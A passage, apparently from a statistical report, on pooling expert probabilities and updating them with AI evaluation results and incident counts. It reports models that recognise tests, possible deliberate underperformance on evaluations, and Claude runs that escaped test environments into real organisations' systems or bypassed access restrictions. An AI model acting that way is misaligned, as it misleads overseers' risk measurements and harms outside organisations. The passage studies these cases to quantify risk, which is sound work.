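Updating this network on the failure gives H a probability of 17.0%, not 19.5%.

The difference comes from rescaling. If H is false, the geometric means are 0.245 for a failure and √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6, for a pass. They add up to 0.845, so the analyst divides both by 0.845 to get probabilities of 29.0% and 71.0%. If H is true, the experts agree, so the geometric means already add up to 1 and rescaling changes nothing. Rescaling therefore raises the likelihood of a failure only if H is false, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 3.67 to 3.10.

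If the sums had been equal, they would have cancelled. The sums are equal when the experts agree about the test under both hypotheses. They can also be equal when the experts disagree to the same extent under each, for example if A gives failure probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and B gives 0.6 and 0.4.

Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, point out the further problem that the result depends on the arrows' direction. The same beliefs about two nodes can be written with the arrow in either direction. In one of their examples, averaging two experts' probabilities node by node gives an event a probability of 50% with the arrow one way and 48% with it the other way, even though the experts' beliefs are the same in both cases.

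The running example behaves similarly under logarithmic pooling. If the arrow runs from the test result to H, the experts give a probability for the result and then a probability of H for each result. The four approaches compare as follows:

| | H before the test | H after a failure | H after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool H alone, average the readings | 6.2% | 19.5% | 1.1% |
| Pool the whole table | 7.2% | 19.5% | 1.1% |
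| Pool by node, arrow from H to the test | 6.2% | 17.0% | 0.9% |
| Pool by node, arrow from the test to H | 7.4% | 19.5% | 1.1% |

Pennock and Wellman prove that no better formula will remove this dependence. Suppose a rule pools each node separately, gives the same result whichever way the arrows point, and keeps any distribution on which all the experts agree. The pooled prior for H can then depend only on the experts' priors for H, because H can be placed at the start of the network. The pooled probability of H given the test can depend only on their probabilities of H given the test, because H can also be placed at the end. Only a rule that copies one expert meets both conditions. This is the network version of the conflict between external Bayesianity and pooling each event separately.

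The analyst can still use a network to store the result of pooling the whole table. Pennock and Wellman's method starts with the last node, where pooling the experts' conditional probabilities directly is correct, and works backwards, correcting each earlier node. In the example, the test node keeps its pooled probabilities of 90% and 29.0%. The analyst then pools the experts' odds for H after a failure, which gives 0.242, and divides by the network's likelihood ratio of 3.10. This gives prior odds of 0.078, or a prior probability of 7.2%. With this prior in place of 6.2%, the network gives H a probability of 19.5% after a failure.

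This correction can change judgments that the experts share. Suppose two experts both give a 50% chance that a model can help attackers and an independent 50% chance that someone will try to misuse it. They also agree on the chance of an attack, except when the model can help and someone tries, where one says 10% and the other 90%. Pooling the whole table lowers the probability that the model can help from 50% to 44.4%. It also makes the two causes dependent, since the probability that the model can help becomes 37.5% if someone tries but stays at 50% if nobody does.

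Pennock and Wellman show that when experts agree that two events are independent, logarithmic pooling preserves that independence if there are only those two events, or in networks where each node has at most one parent. It generally does not preserve independence between two separate causes of the same effect. Linear pooling can lose independence even with only two events. In their example, one expert gives each of two independent events a probability of 50%, and the other gives them 80% and 60%. The averages are 65% and 55%, whose product is 35.8%, but the average probability that both happen is 36.5%.

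### Adding the reason for the disagreement

The analyst can sometimes restore a common likelihood by asking why the experts disagree. Suppose A and B both think that a harmless model fails the test only if the questions leaked, and that a dangerous model fails 90% of the time whether or not they leaked. A puts the probability of a leak at 10% and B puts it at 60%, and both think it is the same for harmless and dangerous models.

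The experts now disagree about whether there was a leak, but they agree about what the test would show with and without one. The analyst can pool their probabilities for the four combinations of H and a leak, then apply the common likelihood. The probability of H after the failure is 17.0%, whether the updating is done before or after pooling.

This answer matches node-by-node pooling because the disagreement about a leak now lowers the pooled entries for dangerous and harmless models by the same factor, 0.845, so it no longer favours H. In the earlier table, the disagreement affected only harmless models, which is why pooling that table gave 19.5%.

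With the reason named, the analyst also knows what to investigate. If someone checks the training data and finds no leak, B's objection no longer applies. The analyst deletes the "leak" entries, and under these assumptions a failure would then prove the model is dangerous. In practice, a harmless model could fail for other reasons, so the analyst would want to give it a small probability of failing even without a leak.

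### Faria and Smith's method

Faria and Smith keep node-by-node pooling and restrict the conditions under which the order must not matter. They call their property *conditional external Bayesianity*.

The group must first agree on the network's nodes and arrows. Its members may disagree about the probabilities, as long as none is zero. If two nodes are parents of a third, an arrow must also join the two parents. Networks like this are *decomposable*. The group can make any network decomposable by adding arrows, but each new arrow removes a statement that two things are independent.

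The evidence must then respect the network. Faria and Smith allow only what they call *cutting* likelihoods, which split into one factor for each node:

$$P(z \mid x) = \prod_{j} P\bigl(z_j \mid x_j,\ \text{parents of } x_j,\ \text{earlier observations}\bigr)$$

Here $x_j$ is the true value of node $j$, and $z_j$ is what the group observes about it. Each observation can bear directly only on one node and its parents. The group must also know the observations about earlier nodes before it uses those about later ones. Together with decomposability, these conditions ensure that learning from the evidence never links nodes that the group agreed to leave unconnected.

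Next, the group pools each node's distribution separately for every combination of its parents' values. Each of these pools must be externally Bayesian for evidence about that node. A logarithmic pool with weights that add up to one meets this requirement, though for yes/no nodes other rules do too.

Finally, the group processes the evidence backwards, from the last node to the first. At each node it works out one agreed likelihood for the evidence and passes that likelihood to the earlier nodes. Every member then uses the group's likelihood instead of their own.

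The damaged log file from earlier shows how this works. A and B both think the file is four times as likely if the model failed as if it passed, but they still disagree about how often harmless models fail. The group starts with the test node:

| Probability that the test failed | A | B | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| If H is true, before seeing the file | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| If H is true, after seeing the file | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
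| If H is false, before seeing the file | 10% | 60% | 29.0% |
| If H is false, after seeing the file | 30.8% | 85.7% | 62.0% |

Each pooled figure in the "after" rows is the same whether the members update before pooling or afterwards, because they agree about the file.

The group needs the likelihood of the file under each value of H. Under the pooled probabilities from before the file arrived, this likelihood is proportional to 4 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 3.7 if H is true and to 4 × 0.29 + 0.71 = 1.87 if H is false, a ratio of 1.98. Applying this ratio to the pooled prior of 6.2% gives 11.5%. If A and B apply the same ratio to their own priors, they get 2.0% and 45.9%, and the logarithmic pool of these is also 11.5%.

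If the file had proved the failure beyond doubt, the ratio would have been 3.10 and both orders would have given 17.0%, so the method does not bring the answer back to 19.5%. It makes the orders agree by having A and B update on a reading of the test that neither of them holds, which puts A at 3.0% instead of 8.3% and B at 57.1% instead of 39.1%. An analyst who receives only A's and B's own posteriors cannot use this method, because it requires their priors and likelihoods separately.

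Faria and Smith acknowledge that the result is weaker than full external Bayesianity. The updating is strictly externally Bayesian only if the network has no arrows. In that case, evidence about one node is irrelevant to the others, and the group has no likelihoods to pass back.

### Different weights for different nodes

In return, the analyst can give each expert more weight on the subjects they know best. Suppose A specializes in evaluations and gets three quarters of the weight on the test node, while B knows more about dangerous models and gets three quarters of the weight on H. The pooled probability that a harmless model fails becomes 17.6%, the likelihood ratio becomes 5.13, and the pooled prior for H is 14.4%. After a definite failure, the probability of H is 46.3% whether the analyst pools before or after updating.

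If A and B had updated on their own readings, and the analyst had then pooled their posteriors, giving B three quarters of the weight, the result would have been 28.3%. B's doubts about the test would have counted three times as much as A's opinion of it, even though A is the specialist on tests.

A node's weights can also depend on the values of its parents. For example, A might get more weight on how harmless models do on the test, and B might get more on how dangerous models do. The proof fails if the weights depend on anything else in the network.

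This flexibility is the main reason Faria and Smith reject the idea that a pool must depend only on the experts' whole joint distributions. That idea leads to Pennock and Wellman's objection about the direction of the arrows, and Faria and Smith accept that the pool depends on how the nodes are ordered. They expect the order in which things happen, or cause one another, to settle the choice in most problems. That is reasonable for an AI evaluation, since a model's abilities affect its test result and not the reverse. The order is less clear for two features of the same model, such as its skills at planning and deception.

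The analyst also has to choose which kind of average to use at the test node. Tammet and colleagues find that a geometric pool is exact when two reports repeat the same evidence. If the analyst instead thinks that either A or B is right about the test, an arithmetic average fits better. The probability that a harmless model fails is then 35%, and the failure raises the pooled probability from 6.2% to 14.5%. Pooling before or after updating still gives the same answer, as long as everyone uses 35%. But if the group has only indirect evidence about the result, such as the damaged file, the arithmetic average at the test node could again give different answers depending on when the group updates it.

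### Which AI evidence fits

In a network, two variables might determine whether an attack succeeds: whether the model can help the attacker, and whether its safeguards hold. A capability test with the safeguards switched off gives evidence only about the first. A trial that counts how often testers get past the safeguards gives evidence only about the second, provided that the model's ability to help does not affect the count. Both kinds of evidence meet Faria and Smith's condition, even if the experts disagree about how accurate the tests are.

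A test of the released model, with its safeguards on, is different, since the model may pass either because it cannot help or because the safeguards stopped it. Suppose the experts give a 50% probability that the model can help and a 50% probability that the safeguards hold, and consider the two independent. They also agree that the model fails if it can help and the safeguards do not hold, and passes otherwise. After a pass, the probability that the model can help falls to one third, and the two are no longer independent. If the group then learns that the safeguards do not hold, the probability that the model can help falls to zero.

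The analyst can prepare for this by adding an arrow between the two nodes before the test. The experts then give two probabilities that the safeguards will hold, one if the model can help and one if it cannot. They may give the same number for both at first, so the arrow adds little work, but it lets the numbers differ after the result comes in.

A confirmed attack raises the same issue. It is evidence about a single node, so it fits the definition of a cutting likelihood. But the attack node has several parents, and the network must have arrows between them before the report arrives. If the group had agreed that those causes were independent, it has to give up that structure to learn from the attack.

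Test recognition is harder to include because it can affect many results at once. A model that recognizes tests might pass one for dangerous abilities and another for deception for the same reason. A network without a node for recognition would omit this shared cause and represent each result as evidence only about its own subject. Adding the node helps only if the experts can say how recognition affects each test, and the effect may vary a lot. In *SayDo*, the models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of hazardous episodes with a single exchange, but in only 6% of those where they controlled a robot step by step. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of recognition in open models and found that they were barely correlated. A single yes/no node for recognition would probably be too crude.

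The method cannot handle some evidence. A finding that only one expert has seen raises the problems of private evidence discussed earlier. An investigation may also persuade some experts that the network is wrong, for example because attackers choose targets based on which safeguards are weak. The experts then have to agree on the network's arrows before they can pool their probabilities again.

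## Updating on incident counts

So far the hypothesis has been either true or false. Risk modelers may instead need to estimate a rate, such as how many times a year an AI system breaks into a real organization's computers. Each expert spreads their probability over the possible rates, and the evidence is a count, such as three incidents in two years. The order of pooling and updating still changes the linear pool's answer but not the logarithmic pool's.

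### Describing a rate

Let $\lambda$ be the average number of incidents a year. If incidents happen independently and the rate stays constant, the number $k$ that occur in $T$ years follows a *Poisson distribution*:

$$P(k \mid \lambda) = \frac{(\lambda T)^k e^{-\lambda T}}{k!}$$

Under the Poisson formula, three incidents in two years have a probability of 18% if the rate is 1 a year and 0.1% if it is 0.1 a year. The formula is the likelihood, so experts who accept its assumptions and agree on the count have the same likelihood.

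The usual prior for such a rate is a *gamma distribution*, written Gamma($a$, $b$). Its density is proportional to $\lambda^{a-1} e^{-b\lambda}$, and its mean is $a/b$. Using this prior is like having already observed $a$ incidents in $b$ years, and for a given mean, more years make the distribution narrower.

Suppose expert A's prior is Gamma(1, 10), which is comparable to having observed one incident in ten years. The mean is 0.1 a year, and A is 95% sure that the rate is between 0.003 and 0.37. Expert B's prior is Gamma(4, 4), with a mean of 1 a year and a 95% range from 0.27 to 2.2. The analyst gives each a weight of one half.

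Multiplying the gamma density by the Poisson likelihood adds $k$ to the exponent of $\lambda$ and $T$ to the rate $b$. The posterior is therefore Gamma($a + k$, $b + T$), so an expert updates by adding the new record to the imagined one.

### Three incidents in two years, or none

After three incidents in two years, A's distribution becomes Gamma(4, 12), with a mean of 0.33 incidents a year, and B's becomes Gamma(7, 6), with a mean of 1.17.

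The logarithmic pool of two gamma distributions is another gamma distribution, and its parameters are weighted averages of the original two distributions' parameters. Carvalho and colleagues give the general result for *conjugate* priors, which keep the same form when updated. The pooled prior here is Gamma(2.5, 7), and adding the three incidents and two years gives Gamma(5.5, 9). Pooling the experts' posteriors also gives Gamma(5.5, 9), which has a mean of 0.61 incidents a year.

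The mean of a linear pool is the average of the experts' means, so update-then-pool gives 0.75. Under pool-then-update, each expert's weight again changes in proportion to the probability that the expert gave to the evidence, here the count. For a gamma prior, that probability is

$$P_i(k) = \frac{a_i (a_i + 1) \cdots (a_i + k - 1)}{k!} \left(\frac{b_i}{b_i + T}\right)^{a_i} \left(\frac{T}{b_i + T}\right)^{k}$$

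where the first fraction is 1 if there are no incidents. A had given three incidents a probability of 0.39% and B had given them 14.6%, so B ends up with 97% of the weight. The pooled mean is 1.15, almost the same as B's own.

If there had been no incidents in the two years, the weight would have moved the other way, with 81% going to A. The pooled means, in incidents a year, compare as follows:

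| | Before the count | No incidents | Three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, either order | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Linear pool, update then pool | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Linear pool, pool then update | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.15 |

Linear pooling before updating gives the estimate that depends most on the incident count. Its estimate after three incidents is nearly six times its estimate after none, compared with about twice for the other two methods. The update uses the same three incidents to revise both the estimated rate and the weight on each expert.

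The choice also affects forecasts. After three incidents, the probability of at least one more in the next year is 44% with the logarithmic pool. With the linear pool, it is 47% if the experts update first and 65% if the analyst pools first.

The logarithmic pool starts lower than the linear pool because A is more confident. The logarithmic pool's mean is an average of the experts' means, weighted by $w_i b_i$. With equal $w_i$, A's ten imagined years and B's four give A 71% of the influence, which the analyst may not have intended.

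Averaging the imagined records also assumes that they overlap. If A and B had each watched a different set of systems, and their priors rested only on those records, the analyst should add the records together. The total would be five incidents in 14 years, or eight in 16 years with the new evidence, which is 0.5 a year. As in the earlier problem of private evidence, the answer depends on how much of their experience the experts share.

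### What happens as data accumulate

With enough incidents, each expert's imagined record becomes a small part of the total, so both experts approach the observed rate. The table continues the example for records with 1.5 incidents a year and for records with none:

| Record | Expert A | Expert B | Logarithmic | Linear, update then pool | Linear, pool then update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 2 years | 0.33 | 1.17 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
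| 15 in 10 years | 0.80 | 1.36 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.36 |
| 75 in 50 years | 1.27 | 1.46 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.46 |
| 0 in 2 years | 0.083 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 0 in 10 years | 0.050 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.053 |
| 0 in 50 years | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.017 |

After 75 incidents, the highest pooled answer is only 8% above the lowest. B still has nearly all of the weight under pool-then-update, but A and B now hold such similar views that the weights hardly affect the pooled answer.

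Years without incidents shrink the absolute differences between the answers but not the ratios. After 50 such years, the answers range from 0.017 to 0.045, so the highest is still 2.7 times the lowest, and the expected harm differs by the same factor. After $T$ years without incidents, A's estimate is 1/(10 + $T$) and B's is 4/(4 + $T$), so B's approaches four times A's as $T$ grows.

The order therefore matters most for rare events, where even a long record may contain few incidents or none. An analyst can judge how much it matters by comparing the number of incidents with the experts' values of $a$. The priors still have a large effect after three incidents, which is fewer than B's imagined four, but a much smaller one after seventy-five.

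When experts start closer together, it takes less data for pooling first and updating first to give similar estimates. In the device example from Carvalho and colleagues, the four experts' beta priors gave probabilities between 16% and 26% to nine survivals in ten trials. If the analyst first combines these priors in an equally weighted linear pool, updating changes the weights only from 25% each to 27%, 24%, 30% and 19%. With linear pooling, the estimated survival probability is 89.3% if the analyst pools first and 89.0% if the experts update first. The logarithmic pool gives 89.9%.

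### Experts who give a single fixed rate

Suppose A is certain that the rate is 0.1 a year and B is certain that it is 1. No count can change either expert's mind, so update-then-pool gives 0.55 a year whatever the count. The logarithmic pool is undefined, because each expert gives the other's rate a probability of zero.

Pool-then-update can only move weight between the two rates. After three incidents in two years, B has 99.4% of the weight. As with the fair coin earlier, one expert usually ends up with nearly all the weight, even if both are wrong.

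Suppose the true rate is 0.3, and several developers report a total of 30 incidents over 100 years of combined operation. The odds are then about 1.2 billion to one in favour of A's rate over B's, so the pooled estimate is 0.1. With the original gamma priors, all three methods would give 0.30 after the same record. The weights would settle near 59% for A and 41% for B, because each expert had considered a rate of 0.3 possible.

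Near-certainty has a similar effect on the logarithmic pool. Carvalho and colleagues point out that if one expert puts all their probability on a single value, the pool does too, and that a very concentrated opinion can also dominate, though less obviously. If A's prior were Gamma(100, 1000), its mean would still be 0.1, but three incidents in two years would raise the logarithmic pool's mean only to 0.11. Pooling linearly before the update would give 1.16. Neither result is attractive if A's confidence is unjustified.

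Analysts should ask experts for a range as well as a best guess, because the width of each expert's distribution affects how far the estimate moves in an update and, in a logarithmic pool, how much influence the expert has. If an old survey recorded only best guesses, the analyst has to supply the widths and should examine them as carefully as the weights.

### Deciding what to count

In the calculations so far, the incident count was known. For AI incidents, determining the count can be harder than updating on it, as a case from 2026 shows.

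In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests, in which a Claude model has to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude broke into a real organization's systems. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online.

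The three incidents involved six test runs, because four runs attacked the same organization. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. This brought the total to seven runs. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

Suppose that A and B had given their gamma priors for incidents of this kind before Anthropic began its hacking tests in February 2025. The period up to the end of July 2026 is 18 months, so $T$ is 1.5. The pooled rate depends heavily on what the analyst counts:

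| What the analyst counts | Count | Logarithmic | Linear, update then pool | Linear, pool then update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents known before the July search | 0 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| The faulty setup, as a single failure | 1 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Incidents found in July | 3 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.26 |
| Incidents known by September | 4 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.45 |
| Separate test runs | 7 | 1.12 | 1.35 | 2.00 |

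With the logarithmic pool, counting runs instead of incidents raises the rate from 0.76 to 1.12. Agreeing on a pooling rule does not remove this difference, so the analyst needs to define an incident before asking the experts and use that definition when counting.

The definition also needs a threshold for severity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases that the company considers much less severe. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of these could count as unauthorized access under a loose definition. The analyst must also decide whose tests to include. Anthropic's September count excludes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported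 from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

The Poisson formula assumes that incidents are independent, but these were related. Four runs of one test attacked the same target, and all four incidents came from one partner's tests with the same kind of fault. Incidents that share a cause come in clusters, so the formula treats the count as stronger evidence about the rate than it is. Counting the faulty setup as a single failure avoids this, but requires a separate estimate of how many break-ins each such failure leads to.

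#### Choosing the exposure

The *exposure* is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. Calendar time is a reasonable measure only if that activity stays fairly steady. An AI developer may run many more tests each year, with models that can do more damage, so counting incidents per test run may be more useful than counting them per year.

The incident rate also depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. The later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mainly because the later search included a lot of activity that was much less likely to lead to a break-in. The first rate is more relevant to a forecast about hacking tests, though its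 denominator omits the runs that the first search missed.

A past rate may not apply to the future. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests when it discovered the problem and has since tightened security around its test environments. If these changes work, the past rate will overstate the future one. The experts would then need to judge how much the changes reduce the rate, which is a separate step from updating on past incidents.

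### Incidents that nobody reported

Before July 2026, an analyst who relied on reports would have recorded no incidents of this kind at Anthropic. The two affected organizations that the company had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. An analyst who treated the lack of reports as 18 months without incidents would have lowered the estimate even though four incidents had already occurred.

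If someone detects and reports each incident with a known probability $d$, independently of the others, the reported count is also Poisson, with a mean of $d \lambda T$. The analyst then adds $dT$ to $b$ instead of $T$. Suppose that only half of all incidents come to light. Three reported incidents in two years then have the same effect as a complete count of three in one year, and the pooled means rise:

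| | All incidents reported | Half reported |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, either order | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Linear pool, update then pool | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Linear pool, pool then update | 1.15 | 1.39 |

Experts may disagree about $d$, in which case they no longer have a common likelihood. In this model, the two orders still agree under a logarithmic pool if the analyst updates the pooled prior using the weighted average of the experts' values of $d$. If A thinks that every incident comes to light and B thinks that half do, the analyst uses a detection probability of 75%, and both orders give 0.65. If the experts are unsure of $d$, each has to average over its possible values, and the posterior is usually no longer a gamma distribution.

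A count alone cannot show whether incidents are rare or hard to detect, because the likelihood depends only on the product of $d$ and $\lambda$. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* addresses a related problem. It estimates steel flows through the US economy from data of unknown accuracy, and estimates the errors in the data at the same time. One year of data reduced the uncertainty about the errors only modestly, and several years reduced it more. The metal entering each stage must equal the metal leaving it, which provides a check on the steel data that incident counts lack.

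A second search can supply some of the missing information. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe, which suggests it would catch most incidents of the same kind. The result is weaker evidence about incidents that leave no clear trace in a transcript, since both searches could miss those.

The fourth incident happened in January, within the 18 months already counted, but was not discovered until August. The analyst should therefore add one to the count and leave the exposure unchanged. Treating it as the first incident of a new period would lower the estimated rate.

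### Incidents that the experts already knew about

An expert who gives a prior in September 2026 has probably read about the July incidents. If the analyst then updates that prior on the same incidents, the analyst counts them twice. In the first example, A's and B's posteriors after three incidents in two years were Gamma(4, 12) and Gamma(7, 6). Mistaking these for priors and adding the record again would treat the data as six incidents in four years, and the mean of the logarithmic pool would be 0.77 instead of 0.61.

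Updating on incidents that the experts already took into account counts them twice, and the error is the same whether the analyst pools before or after updating. The mistake is easy to make because organizations often commission a risk model in response to a serious incident. The simplest protection is to record the date of each answer and the incidents the expert took into account, then update only on later incidents. The exposure must start from the same date. Otherwise the analyst leaves out the known incidents but still counts the time in which they happened.

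If an expert has already included the record, the analyst can sometimes subtract it. Subtracting three incidents and two years from Gamma(7, 6) gives B's original Gamma(4, 4), the prior that the analyst needs to calculate new weights under pool-then-update.

Subtraction works only if the expert updated as the formula requires. Suppose an expert who knows about the three incidents reports Gamma(2, 11). Subtracting would leave −1 incidents in nine years, which is impossible. The expert may have discounted the incidents as irrelevant or picked a round number. Either way, the analyst should ask what the expert would have said without knowing about the incidents, though people find it hard to ignore what they know.

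### Practice in other fields

Fields that combine expert priors with data often pool first, partly because standard Bayesian software takes a single prior. The steel study combined distributions from interviews with eight experts into one prior, then updated it on figures from the US Geological Survey and the World Steel Association. Its stated reason for combining the distributions was the need for a single prior.

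The study set the weights with *seeding questions*, whose answers the analyst can check, such as what share of American pig iron Indiana consumes. These questions test the experts separately from the new evidence. But if the analyst then pools linearly before updating, the new data will change the weights again. The seeding questions alone will determine the weights if the analyst instead uses a logarithmic pool or updates each expert's probabilities before pooling.

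The steel study notes that medical researchers have widely used expert priors to design clinical trials. A trial's designers must choose the number of patients before they have any results, so if that choice depends on expert opinion, they have to combine the opinions first. They could still keep each expert's prior and update it separately when the trial ends. Trial statisticians sometimes do something similar when they analyse the same results with a sceptical prior and an enthusiastic one, to see whether the data would persuade both sceptics and enthusiasts. This avoids pooling, but it doesn't provide the single figure that a risk model needs.

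Nuclear risk assessment also combines information before updating, although its priors come largely from operating records. A single plant may have very few failures of a given pump or valve, so analysts start with a generic estimate from many plants and update it on the plant's own data. One report from the US regulator, the NRC, used records from 1998 to 2002 and covers roughly 50 types of component and 150 combinations of component and failure mode. Valves can therefore have one rate for failing to open and another for failing to close, so analysts define each kind of failure before they count failures.

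The generic estimate may already include the plant's own failures, so updating it on the plant's record would count them twice. With about a hundred reactors in the country, one plant usually adds little to the total. But only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so an industry-wide rate for AI incidents could depend heavily on the company whose record the analyst wants to add.

Nuclear analysts also check the prior against the data. O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data* repeats a warning from Ma and colleagues, who updated the American industry averages in 2021, that analysts should check that the averages are consistent with the plant's data before using them as priors. The same check can be applied to A and B by comparing the probabilities they gave, before the count, to three or more incidents in two years. A gave 0.5%, B gave 32%, and the logarithmic pool gave 5.5%.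 A's figure is low enough that, before pooling and updating in either order, the analyst should find out whether A was using a narrower definition of an incident.

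## Updating on evaluation results in AI risk models

Experts can seldom say how probable an evaluation score would be under each hypothesis. For instance, it is hard to judge how likely an AI model would be to solve 55% of a set of hacking exercises if it doubled the success rate of ransomware attacks, or if it had no effect on that rate. Analysts can avoid this question by asking experts for their posteriors directly. In *conditional elicitation*, experts say in advance what they would believe if a stated result came in. In *re-elicitation*, they answer again after seeing the result.

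In December 2025, the research organization SaferAI used conditional elicitation for models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). Each model estimates the expected damage in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The probability that an attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at each step of the attack, such as getting into a network and moving through it.

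The evidence comes from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. The modelers rank each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick a few to mark levels of capability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain that they ask experts what value the factor would take for attackers with full access to an AI if each chosen task were the hardest it could solve. The expert should assume that the AI solves the task more than nine times out of ten, solves the easier ones too, and usually fails on anything harder.

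Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They answered alone, discussed their answers online, and then answered again. The modelers fitted a probability distribution to each final answer and ran a simulation. Each run picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions for the level the AI has reached, and multiplies the values.

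### A linear pool of conditional answers

Let $s$ be the level that the AI has reached and $R$ the annual damage. Since the simulation picks every expert equally often, its results follow the distribution

$$P_{\text{lin}}(R \mid s) = \frac{1}{9} \sum_{i=1}^{9} P_i(R \mid s)$$

This is a linear pool of posteriors in which each expert's weight is one ninth, whatever the score. SaferAI's procedure is therefore update-then-pool, and the experts do the updating themselves before the score is known.

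A companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), describes a different approach, in which expert judgement supplies a prior and a new evaluation result updates it to a posterior. The cyber models contain no such prior. Their "baseline" is another conditional estimate, which assumes that AI gives attackers negligible help, whereas a prior would average over all the scores an expert thought possible.

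Pool-then-update is undefined for these models because no expert said how probable each score was. A smaller example shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Suppose two equally weighted experts give the probability that an attack succeeds at each of three levels:

| Hardest tasks the AI can solve | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
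| Medium | 15% | 30% | 22.5% | 21.6% |
| Hard | 20% | 70% | 45% | 43.3% |

An AI then solves the hard tasks. Update-then-pool gives 45% with a linear pool. Under pool-then-update, each expert's weight changes in proportion to the probability that expert gave to this result. If Expert 1 had given it 5% and Expert 2 had given it 40%, the answer would be 64.4%, and if those figures were swapped, it would be 25.6%. An analyst who doesn't know these probabilities can say only that the answer lies between 20% and 70%.

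The analyst could fill the gap by applying one set of probabilities for the scores to every expert. The software allows this because all the experts' answers share a single node for each benchmark. But if the experts all give a score the same probability, their weights don't change when that score is observed, so the result would be 45% whether the analyst pools before or after updating.

An analyst who uses a logarithmic pool doesn't need the missing numbers, because they cancel when the analyst rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The pooled probability for an AI that solves the hard tasks is therefore 43.3% whether the analyst pools before or after updating.

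SaferAI could not simply switch to a logarithmic pool. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the fitted distributions have a strict minimum and maximum. If one expert's range ended at 400 attackers and another's began at 500, the logarithmic pool for that factor would be undefined. If the analyst instead pooled the total damage, the pool would rule out any loss above the lowest of the experts' maximums. Distributions with long tails would avoid both problems.

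Taking all the factors from one expert at a time also affects the result. Suppose Expert 1 expects 200 attackers, ten attempts each, a 5% success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, or $20 million a year. Expert 2's estimate for every factor is twice as high, which gives $320 million. The average of the two totals is $170 million. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives $101 million, because it ignores that the expert who expects more attackers also expects them to succeed more often and do more damage.

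With quantities like these, the order of pooling and updating can matter more than it does for probabilities. If the experts had assigned probabilities of 5% and 40% to the observed score, pooling first would raise the average from $170 million to $287 million. Murray and colleagues found that their nine experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. The mean of the experts' pooled distribution for total damage was above the 75th percentile, so a few high estimates had a large effect on the mean.

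### Turning a score into a level

The experts answered for an imaginary AI that solves every task up to a certain difficulty and usually fails beyond it. Real AI systems follow the order of difficulty less closely. The best BountyBench result the modelers had came from the paper that introduced the benchmark, *BountyBench* (2025), in which an OpenAI coding agent found 12.5% of the flaws in up to three attempts each. The five tasks the agent solved were 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in SaferAI's difficulty ranking of 47 tasks.

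To turn this into a level, the modelers add the ranks of the five solved tasks, which gives 113. They then add ranks starting from the easiest task while the total stays below 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so the model treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. In fact, the agent had solved two of those 14 and three harder ones.

The human experts had given no estimates for the 14th task, so the modelers used the nearest easier task that had them, which involved a flaw in a program called LibreChat. They rank this task 13th in their explanation but 16th in their table. If the table is right, they should have used the task ranked third under their rule, and the experts' estimates for that task would probably have been lower.

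The modelers then give the chosen level a probability of 100%. They could instead spread the probability over several levels to allow for errors in the test. Suppose the analyst in the small example thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI is at the medium level and a 30% chance that it is at the hard level. The linear pool gives 29.3% whether the analyst averages over the levels before or after pooling the experts. The logarithmic pool gives 27.4% if the analyst averages first and 28.1% if the analyst pools first. The order matters for the logarithmic pool for the same reason it did with the damaged log file, when the experts agreed only on a final probability.

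A single spread of probabilities also hides the possibility that an AI scored badly because the testers made too little effort or because it deliberately underperformed. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues expect that adding this possibility would create a common cause of underestimated risk in every model, with more influence than any other parameter. To include it, someone would have to judge how often a dangerous AI gets a low score, and conditional elicitation was meant to avoid such likelihoods.

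### When an AI passes the top of the benchmark

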